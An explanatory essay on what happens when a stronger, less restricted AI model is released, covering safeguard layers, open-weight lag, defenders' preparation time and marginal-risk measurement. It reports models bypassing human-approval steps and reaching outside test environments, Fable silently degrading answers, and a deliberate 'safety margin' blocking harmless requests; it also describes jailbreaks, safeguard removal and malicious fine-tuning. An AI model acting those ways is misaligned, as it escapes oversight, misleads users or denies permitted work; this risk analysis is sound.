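# The social effects of releasing a stronger AI model with fewer restrictions

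## What makes a model more capable, and what makes it less restricted?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, code and images and can carry out many kinds of task, from explaining a blood test to writing software. Developers release a model when they let people outside the company use it. Most developers of leading models limit what the public can get from them by adding safeguards, which are measures that stop or discourage harmful use. So far the models with the fewest limits have been weaker than the best restricted ones, so people who defend computer networks, for instance, have had the stronger tools first. Releasing a stronger model with fewer restrictions would reverse that order. It could affect computer attacks, biological weapons, fraud, elections and trust in evidence.

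Any estimate of those effects depends on keeping two scales apart: what a model can do, and what it will do for whom.

### Two scales

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, attributes gains in capability to larger training runs, refinement after the initial training, and extra computing power when a model answers, which lets it work through intermediate steps. The report also describes performance as "jagged", because leading systems manage some very hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from the American AI company Anthropic, lists scores that show the same unevenness among leading models in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 49.1% to 42.8% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, but trailed Google's Gemini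 4 Carbon by 51.4% to 53.9% on a test of business workflows. A frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date, may therefore not be the best at every task, and assessing a particular danger means looking at the model's ability in the skill that danger requires.

A content restriction is a rule about which requests a model will not answer, and safeguards enforce it. How restricted a model is depends on both the rules and whether the safeguards work. A less restricted model answers requests that leading public models refuse, either because its developer chose to allow them or because someone removed its safeguards. Restrictions can also vary by user. For example, a developer may give a hospital laboratory answers that it withholds from the public. The table compares recent models on capability and restriction, using cybersecurity and biology to test restriction.

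| | More restricted | Less restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **More capable** | Claude Fable 5.2, open to everyone | Claude Mythos 5.2, open only to vetted organisations; no model open to everyone |
| **Less capable** | Claude Opus 5.5, with its standard safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6, which has no safeguard that blocks cybersecurity requests; downloaded models whose safeguards someone has removed |

Opus 4.6 belongs in its box only for cybersecurity, and it still declines many other requests. The top right-hand box deserves the most attention. It contains a model that the public cannot use.

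### The layers of restriction

The earliest way to restrict a model is to leave material out of its training data, so that it never learns a skill or learns it badly. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, a mid-2026 model. This kind of restriction works by making the model less capable, so capability and restriction are hard to separate here. A model that lacks a skill will give poor answers to dangerous questions that require it, whatever its rules allow.

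Developers also restrict models through trained refusal, which means training a model further, after its initial training, to decline certain requests. They then test how well the model handles harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, an error that researchers call over-refusal. In its system card for Opus 5, the test report that accompanies the release, Anthropic reported a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's own chat service also adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes each conversation, and the safety instructions in it further improved how the model handled harmful requests. Software developers who connect to the model directly, without a system prompt, do not get that extra protection.

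A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model and its answers, and blocks any it flags as harmful. It runs alongside the main model, so a developer can retrain it in weeks without changing the main model.

Monitoring works more slowly. The developer keeps records of use, searches them for patterns that no single request would reveal, and closes the accounts of people who break the rules. When Anthropic launched its strongest models in June 2026, it began requiring business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

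Finally, a developer can limit who gets access. Under trusted access programmes, vetted users receive a version of a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

How many of these layers remain in place depends on how the developer distributes the model. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, where the developer can apply every layer and withdraw access. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can download, run and alter. A downloaded model still has its trained refusals and the gaps left by its training data, but not the monitoring, account bans and access limits, which are part of the developer's service. The developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but nobody has to run it. People can also remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded, which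 leaves whatever the model never learned as the main restriction, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with a full set of safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In the launch announcement, Anthropic explained that it had kept an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, from the public until such safeguards were ready.

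Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a rival. If no classifier fires, Fable 5 answers with effectively the performance of Mythos 5. If one fires, the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system tells the user. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The arrangement makes sense if the danger lies in uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with the best tools they already had. An attacker gains little from a model that was already on sale, and a harmless user whose request is flagged still gets a usable reply.

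Anthropic said the safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Someone drafting contracts might never have encountered a fallback, while a biologist would have encountered them constantly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Fable 5 also gave degraded answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, as DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* described, and at first it didn't tell users. Anthropic estimated that this restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after complaints and made the safeguard visible.

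For cybersecurity, Anthropic published the four groups into which the classifiers sort requests:

- *Prohibited use* covers things like ransomware or sabotage of a water supply, which offer attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers aim to block all of it.
- *High-risk dual use* covers work that security professionals do daily and criminals do too, such as penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system to find its weak points. Anthropic blocks this as well, until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.
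- *Low-risk dual use* includes looking for software flaws that other available tools can already find. Many such requests pass, but the classifiers still stop a large fraction.
- *Benign use*, such as debugging or installing security updates, should pass, though some of it does not.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk and benign requests, which it calls a "safety margin". A classifier estimates from the text alone how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, blocking mostly affects ordinary users. As an invented example, suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It then blocks 1,998 harmless requests along with the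 99 harmful ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only a single behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, the jailbreaker gains almost nothing dangerous. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding faults, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers without producing a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent them altogether. It aims to make them slow and costly enough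 that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

Within days, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The finding led to a US export-control order and a temporary suspension of both models. Anthropic then tested less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the researchers had only got into the safety margin. This is Anthropic's own judgement, although it says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent coding requests.

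### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has since reduced the blocking in stages. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now reach Fable, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. That model has also improved, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5 by August, so the public gets better answers even to questions that are blocked from Fable.

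Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable search for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. In biology, by contrast, the classifier became more accurate and professional research stayed off limits. A figure for "fewer refusals" doesn't show whether a developer has relaxed its rules or made its classifier more accurate, and the difference matters considerably for misuse.

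As of December 2026, the current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November. They again share one underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as what allows the company to offer it to all users. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most research biology questions and many cybersecurity prompts, and passes them to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than version 5.1 to block a safe prompt. The three percentages cannot be combined to give a current share of sessions, because each measures something different.

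Mythos and Fable have the same underlying skill within each version, so the difference between their benchmark scores shows roughly how much the safeguards reduce performance. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with older models taking over wherever Fable's safeguards were triggered. On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%.

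### What "less restricted" can mean

People use the phrase for three quite different situations.

A developer may loosen its rules on sex, politics and offensive speech. The model might then write explicit fiction, argue for a political party or tell cruel jokes, while its classifiers still block every question about growing a virus. People who hear that a model is "uncensored" may assume it will explain how to make weapons, when the developer has only relaxed its rules on offensive or controversial content.

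Looser rules on dangerous technical help are a separate matter, and Mythos is the clearest example. Members of the life sciences programme get safeguards suited to professional research, while all other safeguards stay in place. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Opus 5 did. A vetted virologist can therefore discuss viruses with it in detail and still be refused help with ransomware.

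A model with no effective rules answers anything it can, for anyone. Such a model is usually a downloaded copy whose safeguards someone has removed. A universal jailbreak of a closed model has nearly the same effect, but the developer can still monitor traffic, close the account and repair the classifier. The downloaded copy is limited only by its capability, so the capability of the best open-weight models matters a great deal when deciding whether to release a model.

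Alignment is a separate question of whether the model itself pursues the aims its developer intended. Restrictions are mainly meant to stop people from misusing a model, whereas a misaligned model can cause trouble even when its user has asked for nothing wrong. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use separately from malfunctions, which include loss of human control. Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and expected much the same of Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls both 5.2 versions Mythos except where the difference matters.

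A model can be well aligned but have weak safeguards, or the reverse. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to try to access resources outside its test environment when it faced an impossible task, so alignment improved in a model with comparatively few safeguards. Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass steps that require human approval, and classifiers that look for dangerous requests from users would do little to prevent this.

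The separation is incomplete because Anthropic counts cooperation with a user's misuse as one form of misaligned behaviour, so trained refusal affects both. A model without its trained refusals would score worse on measures of misaligned behaviour even if it never deceived anyone or acted without permission.

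## How could a less restricted model come to lead the field?

As of December 2026, nobody has offered the public a model that is both stronger and less restricted than the leading models. That could change in four ways. An open-weight developer could overtake the closed companies. A company that already leads could loosen its rules. Someone could steal or leak a leading model's weights. Or the restricted developers could hold back their best models while a rival releases its own.

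### An open-weight developer overtakes

Open-weight models have caught up with particular closed models several times without taking the overall lead. On a composite of four tests, SemiAnalysis scored Meta's open-weight Llama 2 at 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024, but by then OpenAI had released GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched GPT-4o with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, but closed models then moved ahead again. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

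One trend suggests that open models could overtake closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, which Mozilla converts to a lead of about 4.4 months. But the task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

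I would not put much weight on that extrapolation.

A follower can improve quickly by copying the leader, but it has less to copy once it catches up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that researchers suspected GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had become strong partly through distillation from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Chips may also hold Chinese developers back, as one company founder argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Companies with closed models may also gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026).

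An open-weight developer could take the lead in one dangerous skill long before it leads overall. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, its next model, specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5. It did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Its true lead over Fable 5 may also be smaller than the scores suggest, because Fable's classifiers pass many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

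### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score, finding the first closed model that scored as high, and counting the time between the two releases.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi that day, and GPT-5.5 Pro extended the lead to 7.8 points three days later.

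A single model's score is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the gap. Averaging over several models reduces the uncertainty, and Tech Jack Solutions gives Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the average gap as 7 to 11 points. In October 2025 Epoch estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points, so the apparent widening since then may be noise.

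The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

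The high end of the four-to-seven-month estimate comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have underrated them slightly. It warns against applying the result to other fields, so the estimate should not be used for biology.

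Epoch's estimate of the cyber lag is at the top of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on a cybersecurity-only version of the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that finding to 16 October 2026. AISI had tested an older open-weight model on different tasks, and cautioned in July that open-weight developers might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Both results are compatible with a longer lag in October.

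The most recent general measurement gives a shorter lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counted from the day a model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November, when it matched the score of Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no stronger open-weight model had been released in those 29 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Dborin, in *Prediction*, had used a similar look-back method to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on that day.

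So part of the disagreement comes from timing. The gap shrinks whenever an open-weight developer releases a model and grows until the next release, and an average over several months hides these swings. The choice of tests matters too. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and private tests make that harder.

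Artificial Analysis also scores some closed models as the public receives them. Mozilla notes that the Fable 5 score on Artificial Analysis's main index includes the model's fallbacks to weaker models. If the index Raschka used does the same, his figures compare open-weight models with a closed model whose safeguards lower its score, and the underlying technical gap is larger than his figures suggest.

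Counting unreleased models makes the gap larger. A company with closed models has each one for some time before anyone outside can test it, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview 63 days before Fable 5 came out. If Mythos Preview would have matched Fable 5's score, Amazon Ergo was about 240 days behind, not 177. However, a model that stays inside a laboratory doesn't help defenders unless the developer lets them use it or searches for flaws on their behalf.

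### Faster routes

Lag measurements give some warning of an open-weight developer drawing level. The other routes could produce a less restricted leader with hardly any notice.

A closed company can change its rules in a day. In June 2026 OpenAI made its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, both more permissive and more capable, and Axios reported that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Anthropic later took a smaller step by letting Fable search for software vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies still required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. These changes show that a leader can loosen its rules while improving its model, but not that it would do so for everyone. A closed company could also reverse a decision to loosen its rules, which an open-weight developer cannot do once it has released a model.

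Theft would be harder to reverse. A thief who copied the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share would in effect have an open-weight model, without the safeguards that depend on Anthropic's service. The stolen model might be stronger than any on sale, and if the thief kept it private, it would not show up in lag measurements. The main reason to take theft seriously is how much a thief would gain, since the lag figures don't measure how well companies guard their weights.

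The evidence is better that restricted developers may delay a release while a rival goes ahead. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. Government reviews may add to the difference in speed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August that a voluntary White House framework covered certain closed models but not, so far, open-source ones.

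This has already changed which model is best for some users. A small security team without access to Mythos might have found GLM-5.3 more useful than Fable 5 for hunting bugs in August, even though Anthropic had the stronger model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai justified the release partly by arguing that smaller teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving a few closed companies to control them.

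### Preparation time

AISI uses the term preparation time for the period in which defenders can act, between a capability's first appearance under restriction and its availability without the same safeguards. The restricted release of Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, began one such period. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that the model was announced on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave it to selected defenders.

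| Date in 2026 | What became available | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, to selected defenders | 0 |
| 9 June | Fable 5, to everyone, with cybersecurity safeguards | 63 |
| About 28 August | GLM-5.3, as downloadable weights | About 143 |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as downloadable weights | 211 |

Fable 5 did not end the preparation time, because its classifiers blocked the skills that made Mythos Preview dangerous. Most of the evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 did not end it in June either. SecureWorld's *Alert* said GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but AISI rated it level with older Claude models, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, rated it below Opus 4.8 in cyber capability.

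GLM-5.3 is a less clear case. Anthropic's researchers thought that the period had ended. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model's ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview, and wrote that models of this kind "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and has an interest in stressing its danger, but it was also conceding that a rival had caught up in an important skill.

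GLM-5.3 does less well on broader tests. Barry's result suggests that it was six to seven months behind the frontier when it was released in August, which puts it level with the best models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading models did better.

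AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December Moonshot's open-weight model had matched Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The Moonshot model had therefore reached the Mythos class within seven months of Mythos Preview, and arguably within five. Project Glasswing's defenders used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

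### Why the order matters

A head start helps if defenders can finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose defenders, once they have a model, need F days to find a flaw, fix it and have users install the fix. Attackers, once they have theirs, need A days to find the same flaw and build an attack. If the head start is L days, systems stay exposed for F − L − A days, or not at all if the result is zero or less.

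Suppose, as an invented example, that F is 120 days and A is 10 days. If the preparation time, L, is 143 days, defenders finish first and there is no exposure. If L is 64 days, systems are exposed for 46 days. If a developer releases the strongest model to everyone at once, L is zero and the exposure lasts 110 days. If thieves obtain an unreleased model before defenders do, L is negative and the exposure lasts more than 110 days.

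Supporters of open release answer that defenders can use the new model too, and they have good examples. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. In the example, wider access shortens F, and if F fell below A, the order of release would no longer matter.

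A model speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up installing repairs. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Repairs can even help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks. Giving everyone equal access on the same day therefore still tends to favour attackers, at least where updates are slow.

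The head start also has limits. Project Glasswing gave it directly to selected defenders, and other people benefited only if they used software those defenders examined and then installed the fixes. SecureWorld quotes a warning that owners of old security cameras, door-access panels and building controls often lose track of them and seldom update them. For such equipment, F is so long that a few months of preparation make little difference, and the risk depends on how capable the attackers' model is.

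The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a weaker model without restrictions can matter more than a restricted leader. A private model can help criminals with most of the ordinary tasks in an attack without any company watching. Such models can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Saxe's argument is persuasive for routine crime, where attackers don't need the best model. Having the stronger model matters more for previously unknown flaws, because it can find ones the other side has missed.

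In the autumn of 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. However, GLM-5.3 appeared after defenders had spent nearly five months repairing software with Mythos Preview, so the lack of visible change in September is poor evidence of what an April release would have done.

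Lambert became less certain of his view after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by it but admits he is nervous, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive, forced repairs. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For instance, an attacker who exploits a browser still has to get people to visit a harmful website.

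## How is the added danger of a release measured?

Judging a release means estimating its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what criminals can already do with search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and older AI models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess this risk for open-weight models. The same reasoning works for a closed model when its developer loosens the model's restrictions.

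### Six steps

People on different sides of the debate had been talking past each other. Some pointed out that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others replied that the information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims a model is dangerous should work through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
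2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against this list and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had made the world more dangerous, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

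They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because anyone could tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run it on a phone or laptop.

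The low estimate for software flaws explicitly assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. That was true in 2024, but it might not be if the most capable model had fewer restrictions, so the estimate is a poor guide to that case.

### The formula

Kapoor and colleagues give no equation, but a short one captures most of the idea:

Added danger = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H − B

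N is the number of would-be attackers. Each has a chance p₀ of succeeding with the best tool they already have, and p₁ with the new model. H is the harm one successful attack causes, and B is the harm the release helps prevent. Subtracting B is an addition to the six steps, which include no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

In a made-up example, a thousand fraudsters each have a 2% chance of success, a new model raises that chance to 3%, and each success costs victims $50,000. The model then adds 10 successful frauds, or $500,000 of harm. If it also helps banks stop $200,000 of fraud, the added danger is $300,000. If it helps them stop more than $500,000, the release does more good than harm.

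In practice every term is hard to estimate, partly because attackers differ. Developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), which proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A novice and a state laboratory gain very different amounts from the same model, so an assessor should calculate the added danger for each group and add the results. N can also grow, because an easier tool may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried.

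Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The formula avoids this problem because it multiplies by the number of attackers and the harm of each success.

The most contested term is p₀, because it depends on the baseline, which is the situation the assessor compares the release with. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing centres, tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build complete attacks on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the best earlier open-weight model scored 24%. Kimi K3 therefore added 8 percentage points for someone who already had that earlier model. It added 32 for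 a novice who could build none of the attacks alone, and nothing for someone with full use of a leading closed model, since those scored much higher. The choice of baseline affects estimates of the chance of a successful crime in the same way, although a test score does not measure that chance.

Some companies measure a new model's added danger against a world without modern AI (a pre-AI baseline), and others against the most dangerous models already available (a post-AI baseline). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they meant.

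### How small increases build up

A post-AI baseline includes the danger from models already released, so it rises with every release. If ten models come out in turn and each adds 5% to the danger left by the previous ones, the total danger rises by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though no single model added more than 5%.

Small errors in measurement build up over several releases. If each release adds 8% to the danger but its developer measures only 5%, the danger more than doubles over ten releases.

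Bengio and colleagues also write in the *International AI Safety Report* that increases in risk can compound into a substantial rise in total risk even if each release seems acceptable. They add that estimating how a model will change risk after release is complex and depends on the circumstances. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that shifting baselines hide the rise in total risk, and compares this to a frog not noticing that the water is heating up.

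One remedy is an absolute limit on danger that no release may exceed, whatever competitors have done. In the example, all ten models would pass a rule that lets each release add at most 5%, but the ninth would fail a rule that caps the total at 50% above the starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially, and argues against justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends that developers release weights only when they have credible evidence that people can manage the risks.

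Other industries seldom let a company measure its safety against its rivals' failures. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Absolute limits also have problems. Williams and colleagues accept that total risk is harder to measure than a difference in risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. A cap can also seem arbitrary, because the ninth developer in the example adds the same percentage as the first, and blocking its model does nothing about the eight that attackers can already use. Someone must also define the limit clearly enough for others to check it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they had defined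 tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could verify, and all of them scored below 25%.

A fixed baseline would solve part of the problem without requiring agreement on a limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use historical rates, past cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk of an attack without AI, and then how to estimate the risk AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. If every developer used the same pre-AI baseline, the tenth developer in the example would have to report the total increase of 63% as well as its own 5%. I think developers should publish both figures, because the smaller shows what blocking a single release would achieve and the larger shows how much danger people already face.

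### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, but refusal rates reveal little about a model whose refusals anyone can remove. Before the release, OpenAI researchers therefore built a harmful version of the larger model to try to find out how dangerous malicious users could make it (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

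In a method called malicious fine-tuning, researchers first trained a model to comply with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

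To estimate marginal risk, the researchers compared the biology version with three open-weight models that attackers could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. As a rough check on absolute danger, they also compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

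In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most biology tests another open model already came close to the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered model fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

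The version trained for hacking performed worse than o3, and the extra training barely helped. On simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too soon, which more hacking practice did little to correct.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

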